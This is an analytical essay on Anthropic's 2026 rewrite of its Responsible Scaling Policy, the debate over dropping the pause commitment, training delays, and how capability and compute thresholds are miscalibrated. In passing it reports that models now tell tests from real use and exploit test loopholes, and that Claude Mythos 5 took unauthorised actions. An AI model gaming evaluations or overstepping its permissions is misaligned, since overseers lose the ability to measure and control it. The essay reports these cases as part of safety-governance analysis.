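Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. The table sets out the main changes.

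| Subject | Before version 3.0 | From version 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards not ready when a model reaches a threshold | Anthropic pauses development and deployment | No general promise to pause |
| Existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Anthropic keeps them whatever its rivals do |
| Protecting model weights from theft by states | Expected at higher levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
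| Plans for future safeguards | Standards for later levels, mostly undefined | A public Roadmap of specific, non-binding goals |
| Public account of risk | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report on overall risk every three to six months |

Anthropic gave up its promise to add stronger safeguards before going further, but it did not lower any safeguard already in use. Its main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

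Anthropic gave two further reasons. Tests had proved too ambiguous to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, and the US government had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. The pause commitment would have formally remained but required little, and few outsiders would have noticed.

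The Risk Reports, the most substantial addition, cover the models Anthropic sells and some that it uses only internally. In them, the company must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it decides to go ahead largely because rivals pose the same danger, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint directors, must both approve the report. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues at length that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misaligned behaviour. It also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models having stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

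By July Anthropic had revised the new policy four times but had not restored the pause commitment. In April it added a statement that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, and later that month it let the trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Version 3.4, effective 8 July, requires the company to disclose when it redacts a public report. It also cut the guaranteed audience for fully unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on 2 December, with version 3.4 still in force.

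Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic still promises to delay a model that can largely automate AI research if the company clearly leads the field, or if every serious rival has strong safeguards and Anthropic does not. Anthropic decides whether either condition holds. Its board can also amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but does not need the trust's approval.

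### What the old policy achieved

Karnofsky led the effort to replace the old policy, but he believes the old policy made Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak (trick into giving help they should refuse). To meet the ASL-3 standard, researchers built classifiers, which are AI filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers for material on chemical and biological weapons. He says they prioritized this work largely because of the RSP.

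Much of the difficulty was organisational. Someone had to build the filters into every product, keep them cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and decide who should be exempt. Partners selling the model on their own platforms had to run the same filters. Karnofsky thinks that without the policy some teams would have made this a priority and others would not, and that the protection would have been weak. He is less sure that it was worth the effort.

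Karnofsky attributes the effect mainly to publicity, since everyone at the company knew that its leaders had announced the goal and would be embarrassed to miss it. If he is right, a company could get most of the benefit from a public target with no pause attached, which is what the Roadmap offers. But in those years the policy combined a public goal with a threatened pause, and nobody can observe how hard the same teams would have worked with the public goal alone. Karnofsky concedes that embarrassment is a weaker incentive than the prospect of having to stop training.

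### How Karnofsky says it did harm

Karnofsky's most serious charge is that the pause commitment put pressure on the company's judgment of its own models. Anthropic's leaders thought their models could well cross the next major thresholds within two years. The old policy seemed to require the company to then protect them against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no way to do this in time without pausing, possibly for years. Staff therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that a model was below the threshold or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

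Just before the rewrite, Anthropic's assessments left a lot of room for such pressure. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold for AI research. Crossing it would have required a written case about misalignment risks. Anthropic added that ruling out a crossing was becoming increasingly difficult and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. This supports Karnofsky's description of the problem, but it also fits a less flattering account, in which Anthropic dropped the pause commitment because it was running out of grounds for saying that its models were below the thresholds.

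Karnofsky predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about risk once doing so no longer forced it to pause. This prediction has been partly tested once. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amendment to its investor prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expected of future models (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). That threshold was developed from one that Karnofsky had feared would force a pause.

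The timing fits his prediction, but there are other explanations. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face legal liability, so it has a separate reason to be candid. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also thought that Anthropic might have recognised the threshold late. Five days earlier, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had concluded that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed it already, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Removing the pause may have reduced the pressure without making the company's assessments fully timely.

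If a company with a launch at stake cannot judge its own models fairly, it could keep the pause commitment and have outsiders judge them. Karnofsky considers outside review promising but untested, and says that suitable reviewers are hard to find, partly because so many people in AI safety have social or financial ties to Anthropic's staff. Outside review would not have solved the other problem he raises, that the company could not meet the requirement once a model had crossed the threshold.

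Karnofsky's second criticism is that rigid rules lead people to satisfy the wording and forget the purpose. He argues that this is most likely when the people who must carry out a requirement think it is unreasonable. They are often the employees who care most about safety, so compliance takes them away from work they believe would do more good. Staff also disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard meant. Some believed it required preventing even a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the model weights, which Karnofsky thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Others believed it required less, and he thinks Anthropic would probably have met that lower standard without some of its most demanding controls.

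The schedule that made teams test often instead of well is an example that doesn't depend on Karnofsky, since Anthropic reported the problem in 2024, before he joined full-time. The company fixed it by changing the schedule. In its compliance review that year, Anthropic found that it had completed one round of tests three days late and had left basic techniques out of some of the tests, and it concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. Faults like these are a good reason to let a developer amend the details of a commitment, but they do not show that it must be able to drop the pause.

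Karnofsky's third example is security. The RSP led Anthropic to focus on preventing the theft of model weights, and in practice on a few measures against it. The most prominent was a limit on how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy the weights, which are a very large file. He considers this a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew effort from routine security work that would have protected the company against many more kinds of attack. He also accepts blame for having emphasised weight theft in earlier proposals.

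This complicates the case for a fixed minimum with discretion above it, because protecting model weights seemed like one of the safest requirements to include. Karnofsky still calls it extremely important, but says that even a sound requirement can take people away from something better. He presents this as a worry rather than a finding, and gives no figures for what the company neglected.

The fourth charge is that some goals were too distant to motivate anyone. Anthropic organised itself to reach ASL-3, which was demanding but possible, but it did not do the same for ASL-4. Staff could gamble on ideas that would probably fail, or improve security bit by bit and hope that the requirement did not arrive soon. Anthropic quotes the research organisation RAND's view that its strictest level of security, meant to protect against the most capable states, is "currently not possible". Karnofsky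 concludes that companies should set ambitious but achievable targets.

The Roadmap's early record is consistent with this. By 2 April, less than six weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic had met two of its goals, including one to launch research projects on unusually strong security. It replaced that goal with more detailed ones, since launching a project is much easier than completing it. A harder goal was to build an internal system that found as many ways around Anthropic's biological and chemical filters as all the outside participants in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company set this goal in February with only "moderate confidence" and met it in October, almost three months early.

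A company that chooses its own targets can choose easy ones, so a high success rate means little by itself. More importantly, Anthropic based the old requirements on what it thought would make its models safe, whereas it bases the Roadmap goals on what it thinks it can do. If what it can do falls short of what safety requires, it can meet every goal while the risk remains too high. The new policy requires the company to disclose this in a Risk Report.

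All four charges rest on Karnofsky's view that pausing alone would usually be a mistake. He thinks some rivals close to the frontier would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. He does not expect a pause to alarm governments either, because the evidence would be too unclear. More than nine months after applying ASL-3 safeguards, and despite a large randomised trial, Anthropic could not show whether the biological risk from its models was low or high. He fears that a company that paused on such evidence would appear to be raising a false alarm.

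He says that a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but that he cannot describe them well enough in advance to commit to pausing. This is the option-value argument applied to a real company, where the people who retain the choice have the most to lose from pausing.

### The critics' case

Habryka's main objection is that Anthropic never made a commitment. He argues that a developer has not committed to pausing if it can change the conditions for a pause at any time. A pause ultimately depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea, and the RSP did not say when they would. He thinks the honest course would have been to tell people that the RSP was an internal document, published for transparency, and that Anthropic was making no promises about it.

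If Anthropic made no commitment, it had none to break, and Habryka's complaint about what employees told him is best understood as one about misrepresentation. People acted on what they took for a binding promise, while the company kept the power to withdraw it. Habryka also says employees told him that Anthropic might revise the policy as it learned more, which he considers very different from keeping the policy only if rivals adopted something similar.

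People disagree about how much others relied on the promise. Habryka recalls that around 2023, those worried about AI had to choose between asking governments to slow development directly and working on tests and conditional commitments. He guesses that about 60 percent of the field's talent and funding went to the second approach. Another researcher thought he overstated the share. A different critic wrote that people had made career decisions because of the pause commitment. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what and who changed their plans.

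Nobody has measured this reliance, and much of the effort Habryka describes would have been useful without any pause commitment. Still, his account suggests that some of the best-informed people relied on a promise the company could rewrite, so revising such a promise can do some of the same harm as breaking one.

Critics also reject Karnofsky's claim that the rewrite was ordinary learning. They had expected Anthropic to adjust its thresholds and safeguards, not to abandon the principle of stopping if the safeguards were not ready. Karnofsky answers that a completely new kind of policy was always likely to change radically, and that he would never have agreed to a policy in which only the details could change. Version 2.2 presented the pause commitment as the definition of the policy, which supports the critics.

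One critic also objects to the claim that a careful company must keep up with careless ones, because being careful is not a permanent trait. If Anthropic moves as fast as its least careful rival, the critic argues, it is no longer clearly the careful company whose leadership would benefit the public. Anthropic could reply that it can match a rival's speed and still have better safeguards. Outsiders can partly check this by comparing the companies' Risk Reports and similar documents.

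Several critics thought that Karnofsky treated weak political support for regulation as a given, even though Anthropic's leaders help to shape it. They argued that if competition was forcing the company to give up a promise it considered important, it should have said so as loudly as possible. Karnofsky agrees that society cannot leave AI safety to the companies, and he sees the new reports and outside reviews as steps towards regulation. One critic also noted that Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, stood to become very rich when the company sold shares to the public. That does not refute Karnofsky's arguments, but it affects how far readers should trust his testimony about daily life at the company, which outsiders cannot check.

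The two sides disagree less about how the old policy worked than their tone suggests. The critics do not show that Karnofsky is wrong about the pressure or the misdirected effort, and he does not claim that Anthropic would still stop wherever the old policy would have required it to. They disagree over whether Anthropic would have kept its promise when doing so hurt the company. Karnofsky believes that no leading developer would pause for long because of such a policy. If he is right, Anthropic gave up only a false assurance, but the public lost a real protection if the promise had even a modest chance of holding.

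### GovAI's assessment

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who had no part in the rewrite, viewed it negatively at first but became more positive. Their greatest worry was that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without the promised safeguards would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps action by regulators, and a pause would have been a credible warning to governments. Williams and Freund expect a much weaker reaction if Anthropic says in a Risk Report that a model's risk is too high but releases it anyway.

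They were less worried than some critics because they had never thought a pause likely, and because Anthropic had always been able to opt out if rivals did not match it. They also saw a risk that other developers would copy the removal of the commitment without copying the new reports. This could matter a good deal because many of them had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

Williams and Freund defend the rewrite by comparing three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and invoked its exception for competition, which would have tempted it to play down how much risk its own models added. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why. Williams and Freund prefer the third option because they would rather a company be honest about its limits than keep a commitment it will not follow.

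They nevertheless think that Anthropic could have committed to more, such as a minimum level of staffing or spending for its safety goals, or board approval for releasing models above a certain capability. Such commitments would have been a small burden. The company also still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact, and outside review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances. Their verdict depends on how Anthropic uses the new policy and how other companies respond.

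The comparison is persuasive if a pause was as unlikely as they believed. It is less persuasive if Anthropic would have accepted a limited delay, because the old policy could then have produced useful and tolerable delays. Later in 2026, Anthropic showed that it would accept some delay.

### Delays without a pause commitment

According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks over the summer after two incidents that it reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. OpenAI had already disclosed a similar pause. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

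On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, for its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues the goals its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Amodei was willing to extend it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models for similar reasons. Anthropic also announced that it would wait 14 days before using each new leading model to help improve later ones.

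Anthropic appears to have chosen to wait, since version 3.4 does not seem to have required the delay. One of its remaining promises applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon match it, and Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The other applies only if there is strong evidence that all serious rivals have good safeguards, and Amodei did not present the delay as a way to catch up with theirs.

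Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If the gap between companies is three months, a six-week delay is nearly half of it. Like the earlier delays that Anthropic reported to investors, this one is evidence that a developer free to continue will sometimes wait. It is also relevant to Karnofsky's doubts about security. Anthropic made protecting model weights a main reason to delay even though no rule required it to focus on them, so its earlier emphasis on them was probably not just a product of the old policy.

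Six weeks is far shorter than the years-long halt that Karnofsky feared under the old policy. Anthropic also acted from a strong position, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. A company short of money, or about to lose its place among the leaders, might decide differently. Outsiders also cannot see when Anthropic considered a delay and decided against it, because companies have more reason to publicise the delays they choose.

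It is also unclear how the old policy would have worked in the same situation. Three weeks before the announcement, Anthropic had said it had met its threshold for automated research. If it had kept the pause commitment and reached the same conclusion, it might have had to wait until it could resist theft by states, however long that took. It might instead have avoided reaching that conclusion, as Karnofsky's account would suggest, or amended the policy first. Six weeks could therefore be either much less cautious or more cautious than what the old promise would have produced.

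Some critics thought the new steps were far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where he thinks the only safe course is to stop the car. He had taken Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow to 50, but after the November essay he revised that to 85.

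Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. This is a stated intention, and the company's own leaders would decide when it applied.

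## How safety thresholds turn out to be set wrong

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment partly because its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Other developers face the same difficulty. Some thresholds will be set wrong, requiring safeguards too early, too late or for the wrong capability. The harm from making such a threshold permanent depends on which of these mistakes the developer made.

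### Kinds of miscalibration

A threshold that is too low covers harmless models, so the developer pays for safeguards that protect nobody, and customers with legitimate questions get refusals. If nobody can change the threshold, these problems recur with every new model and grow as more models cross it. They are at least easy to see, and the people affected have good reason to collect evidence that the threshold is wrong.

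A threshold that is too high lets a developer release a dangerous model without breaking its promise, and people may notice the error only after the model has done harm. The developer can still add safeguards before a model reaches the threshold, which limits the damage from making the threshold permanent. The danger is that legislators, or the developer's own staff, will assume that any model below the threshold is safe.

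A threshold can also rely on a poor proxy for the capability people worry about. A biology quiz can flag a model that can answer textbook questions but is little help in a laboratory. Tests can also miss a dangerous capability. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests.

Sometimes nobody can measure what the rule specifies. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold safety buffer, so that tests would give warning well before a larger model reached a threshold. In its 2024 compliance review, Anthropic said its techniques could not predict confidently across such a gap and it had relied on rough predictions instead. If the buffer had been binding, the company would have had to stop or certify something it did not know.

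Finally, the threshold may be in the right place but require a safeguard that doesn't address the risk. Under Anthropic's version 2.2, a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job required better protection against theft. That protection doesn't stop the model from misbehaving inside the company, so the policy also required a written case about misalignment. A suitable safeguard can also cover too few uses of the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company left these chats unfiltered over eleven months. A promise to filter only what customers see would have allowed this.

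### Weighing false alarms against misses

An example with invented numbers shows how false alarms and misses trade off. Suppose developers build 100 models, 10 of them dangerous. A false alarm, which puts safeguards on a harmless model, causes 1 unit of harm. A miss, which leaves a dangerous model without safeguards, causes 10.

| Threshold | Misses (out of 10) | False alarms (out of 90) | Total cost |
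| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 1 | 30 | 40 |
| High | 4 | 5 | 45 |
| Low, and frozen while models get better at the test | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Revised too leniently | 8 | 1 | 81 |

The low threshold is slightly better than the high one. It causes 25 more false alarms but prevents 3 misses, so it is worthwhile if a miss does more than about 8.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. Suppose that crossing the threshold triggers a pause instead of a filter, so that each false alarm does 3 units of harm. The total harm is then 100 units with the low threshold and 55 with the high one. A threshold that is right for requiring a filter can be wrong for requiring a pause, even if the models and the test are the same.

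In the third row, the developer has frozen the low threshold, and newer models pass the test whether or not they are dangerous. A revision that restored the test's original accuracy would cut the cost from 80 to 40. In the last row, the developer was free to revise the threshold but changed it too much, which is marginally worse than keeping the outdated rule. The value of being able to revise a threshold therefore depends on how the developer would revise it.

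### Biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for a new model without having shown that the model was dangerous. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it.

Anthropic has been in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity" ever since. Its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, and the large laboratory trial it supported did not settle how great the risk was.

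*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of this kind, which may be the one Anthropic supported. The trial assigned 77 novices to use large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots, and 76 to use only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks involved in producing a virus from its genetic material. The main measure, fixed in advance, was whether a participant completed three core steps: growing cells, cloning DNA and producing the virus.

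In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2 percent), as did five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The study found no significant benefit from the models, but its results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

Some results suggested that the models helped. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Among participants who finished the study, 80 percent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63 percent of the internet group. That difference was significant, but it is weaker evidence than the comparison of everyone who started, because people who finish a study may differ from those who leave.

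It was hard to get a clear answer from the trial because so few people succeeded. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as took part, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in success from 5 to 10 percent. Karnofsky suggested in his primer that a model might cross the threshold if it gave a novice more than a 10 percent chance of producing and releasing a weapon. With 4 successes among 77 people, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 13 percent, and the steps tested are only part of making a weapon.

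Results from computer-based tests are much more alarming. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. On a test of virology knowledge, novices with the models scored 0.277 on average, against 0.051 for those with only the internet. The two studies used different tasks, so their results do not contradict each other. Together they suggest a threshold tied to written questions would trigger much earlier than one tied to laboratory work.

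Better studies may not end the ambiguity soon. Anthropic notes that laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. If a trial of mid-2025 models is published in February 2026, its results cannot rule out a risk from the models available by then. If each new generation arrives before researchers finish testing the last, a company could go years without being able to rule out the risk or show that it exists.

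The effects of a permanent rule to act whenever a risk cannot be excluded would depend on what the rule requires at each safety level. Anthropic said it had applied the ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost, so keeping them through a long period of doubt is a modest burden for protection against a catastrophe. A rule that required a pause during the same period could stop the company for years over a model that turns out to be harmless. Someone who expects that failing to catch a dangerous model would kill millions of people might still prefer the pause, but would have to argue that rivals would not build the same model.

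Anthropic has changed its threshold for more advanced biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.0 referred to models that significantly help expert-backed teams make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. In version 3.4, the harm need only be comparable to COVID-19, but the model must be able to replace one of the few hundred or so leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The new wording covers less destructive weapons but seems to require more help from the model. It also suggests comparing models with the best ones from 2023, which would stop the standard from slipping as people get used to more capable AI.

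### Automated AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has changed more than its biological threshold. Such a model could make every other dangerous capability arrive sooner, leaving people less time to prepare.

| Version | Threshold | Main response in the policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.2 (May 2025), lower level | A model can fully do the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security and a written case that misalignment risks are acceptable |
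| 2.2, higher level | A model can dramatically speed up progress in scaling AI | At least ASL-4 security, against theft by states |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Goals for security, monitoring and alignment tests, and externally reviewed Risk Reports |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation | The same kinds of goals and reports |

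The old lower level described a junior researcher's job. It can be hard to tell whether a model has reached that level, because a model can be much better than a junior researcher at some parts of the job and much worse at others. The policy included a simpler checkpoint: Anthropic would treat both research thresholds as ruled out if a model could not complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Like the biology quizzes, the checkpoint was useful only while models failed it.

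Version 3.4 instead measures the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace would mean two ninefold gains in one year, or an 81-fold gain. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily achieve this, because progress also depends on factors such as computing power.

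The company must also decide what rate of progress counts as normal. Version 3.0 used the rate from 2018 to 2024. Version 3.4 uses the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, or the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help, whichever is higher. Zinner reports that in August the company was fairly confident that progress had sped up in 2025 for reasons other than AI. If Anthropic counts that faster year as normal, progress has to be faster still to cross the threshold. However, the new definition lets the company act on a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed.

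Anthropic's investor filings in the autumn of 2026 show how hard this definition was to apply. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had happened before. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on expected progress. A document released the day before had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold, though this assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the announcement was about the direction of the company's research and the document was about a single model.

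Anthropic's August report put the acceleration in AI progress at less than a factor of two, the threshold. In its earlier review, METR calculated from the private version of the report that the factor was 1.97. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold in July, although METR considered it plausible that the company had. No available measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2 with any confidence.

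Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter. METR's researchers had about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and also interviewed staff (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of this to AI. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors, and that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

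A permanent threshold based only on observed progress would probably have triggered too late, because a trend in finished models reflects research done months earlier. Including expected progress solves that problem, but the decision then depends on forecasts. METR could not publish some of Anthropic's forecasts. A developer that wanted to avoid the threshold could lower its forecast slightly, and few outsiders could object.

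Anthropic did not do so, but meeting the threshold no longer meant it had to pause. Later that month it did more than the threshold required. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was delaying its next model and moving more than 100 additional technical staff into alignment, security and safeguards.

### Training compute

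Lawmakers have mostly based thresholds on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, rather than on capability tests. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models above 10^26. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 uses the same figure to define the frontier models it covers.

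Both thresholds reflect the state of the industry in 2023. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model that year, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the European threshold covered the most capable models then available. The American threshold was above any model publicly known at the time, so it would apply mainly to the next generation. Neither threshold marks a point at which models are known to become dangerous. Compute was attractive as a measure because more of it had usually produced more capable models, and because a developer can estimate it before training begins and document it afterwards.

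Since then, developers have learned to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If methods become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a capability that took 10^25 operations in 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^23 in 2026. That is far below both thresholds, so a law meant to cover models with this capability would now miss many of them.

The largest training runs have also grown, to perhaps 10^27 operations. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations is no longer near the frontier, so a law meant to cover only the most capable models would now cover too many. The same threshold can be too low for this purpose and too high for another, so lawmakers who want to correct it must first decide which purpose they meant it to serve.

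Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in AI models increasingly come after initial training, including from letting a model use more computing power to work through a problem before it answers. The European and Californian rules both count later rounds of training toward their thresholds, but neither counts the computing power a finished model uses to answer its users. A model below the threshold that spends a long time on each question might therefore outperform one above it that answers at once.

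Anthropic ran into this problem when deciding how often to test its models. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full assessment when "effective compute", which adjusts for better methods, had grown fourfold. The company had no comparable measure for improvements made after training, so it also required an assessment once six months' worth of them had accumulated. Elapsed time is an even cruder proxy than compute, but it guarantees another assessment.

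Adjusting the legal lines by formula would create new errors. If the European line had fallen threefold a year since 2023, it would now be about 3.7 × 10^23, only slightly more than the estimated compute behind GPT-3, a 2020 model that is weak by current standards. The lower line would cover efficient modern models, but also many old or inefficient ones. The European law deals with errors case by case. A company can argue that a model above the line poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the line as posing one.

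### Whether a crude line can be better

A rule with known faults may still work better than a more accurate one that people can dispute when it has to be applied. METR needed privileged access and many weeks to conclude that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its research threshold, whereas a regulator can check a compute figure against a company's records. The company also knows before training whether the rule will apply, which gives it time to prepare and leaves its managers less room to rationalize a convenient answer.

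The numerical example supports this argument up to a point. The outdated threshold that flagged 80 harmless models produced about the same total loss as the lenient revision that missed 8 dangerous ones. If each miss counted as a loss of 20 instead of 10, the outdated threshold would be much better, with a total loss of 80 against 161. If each false alarm counted as 3 and each miss as 10, it would be much worse, at 240 against 83.

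A crude threshold is better suited to triggering a duty to test or report than a duty to stop. Companies that cross the European or Californian threshold have to do things like assess risks and publish information, which is a burden but still lets them release the model. If they had to stop at 10^26 operations, every fault in the measure would matter far more, and developers would have a strong incentive to train to just under the limit and make up the lost capability afterwards.

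### Which way thresholds have moved

The case for fixed thresholds is stronger if developers usually revise theirs to suit themselves. Anthropic publishes its old policies and a log of changes, so its record is unusually easy to examine. The table lists the main changes to what its thresholds measure, with a judgement of whether each made the policy stricter or looser.

| Change | Likely direction |
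| --- | --- |
| March 2025: adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Stricter |
| February 2026: adds a threshold for sabotage by AI systems | Stricter |
| February 2026: removes the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job | Looser |
| February 2026: removes radiological and nuclear weapons | Looser |
| April 2026: specifies that AI progress must double, not researchers' productivity | Looser for anyone who had read it the other way |
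| May 2026: rewords the threshold for advanced biological and chemical weapons | Mixed |

The count alone is only weak evidence of a drift towards leniency, but the timing of the changes is stronger evidence. When Anthropic added the threshold for state weapons programmes, it had not yet defined the accompanying safeguards. Its main response to the sabotage threshold was to describe the risk in reports. Neither addition immediately required much of the company. By contrast, it removed the entry-level researcher threshold two weeks after saying that it was becoming hard to show that its models had not crossed that threshold.

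Some of the looser changes have reasonable explanations. Williams and Freund suggest Anthropic may have dropped radiological and nuclear weapons because it no longer thought AI was likely to cause a catastrophe through them. Anthropic described the April change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy. A count also treats every change as equally important, although losing a threshold that is about to apply matters more than gaining one that may never apply.

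Terms outside the thresholds have also loosened. The first policy let Anthropic relax its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund note that the second version also allowed this when any rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The 2025 assessment of 12 frameworks found that some other companies had apparently weakened commitments without explanation. This evidence suggests that revisions tend toward leniency, but not that every revision is self-serving.

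Developers can also depart from a threshold in the cautious direction, as Anthropic did when it adopted biological safeguards without proof that its model needed them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expects that if a model stays below the threshold but obviously poses the kind of risk the threshold was meant to detect, the company will act as though the model had crossed it.

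Mowshowitz would like companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing should not count. A company that did so would sometimes protect a harmless model at unnecessary expense, but outsiders would learn that it does not make exceptions just because its staff feel confident. That reassurance may well be worth the expense of a filter or an extra round of tests. A pause of several months over a model that everyone involved believes is harmless would be much harder to justify, and harder for the company to keep to.

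## What outside enforcement can block and discourage

Developers that revise their own thresholds have tended to loosen them, which is a reason to let outsiders object. But an outsider who can block a self-serving change can often block a sensible one too. The harm depends mainly on whether the outsider can force the company to keep its old promise or can only penalise it for breaking or concealing one.

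### How a right to enforce becomes a power to block

Suppose a developer has promised to put a strict filter on any model that passes a biology quiz. The quiz turns out to flag harmless models, so the developer announces that it will use a laboratory test instead. An outsider with the right to enforce the promise objects that switching tests is a breach, because the promise was based on the quiz. A court or regulator must then decide whether the developer was allowed to make the change. Until then, the developer must either keep the filter on or risk a finding that it broke its promise. The outsider can offer to drop the objection in return for something it wants.

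Some invented figures show why the developer might accept such an offer even if the objection is weak. The unnecessary filter costs $2 million a month in lost sales. The case takes a year and costs $3 million in legal fees, and the developer has a 25 percent chance of losing. If the outsider can have the amendment suspended, losing means keeping the filter for two more years. If the outsider can't, losing means a $1 million fine.

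| Cost to the developer of fighting the case | Outsider can have the amendment suspended | Outsider can only seek a fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Following the old rule for a year | $24 million | None |
| Legal costs | $3 million | $3 million |
| Expected cost of losing | $12 million | $0.25 million |
| Total | $39 million | $3.25 million |

With suspension, the developer is better off making any concession worth less than $39 million than fighting. Even if it were certain to win, it would concede up to $27 million, nearly all of it to avoid the delay. If only a fine is at stake, the developer would concede much less to settle with the outsider. Shortening the case to three months would cut the $39 million to $21 million.

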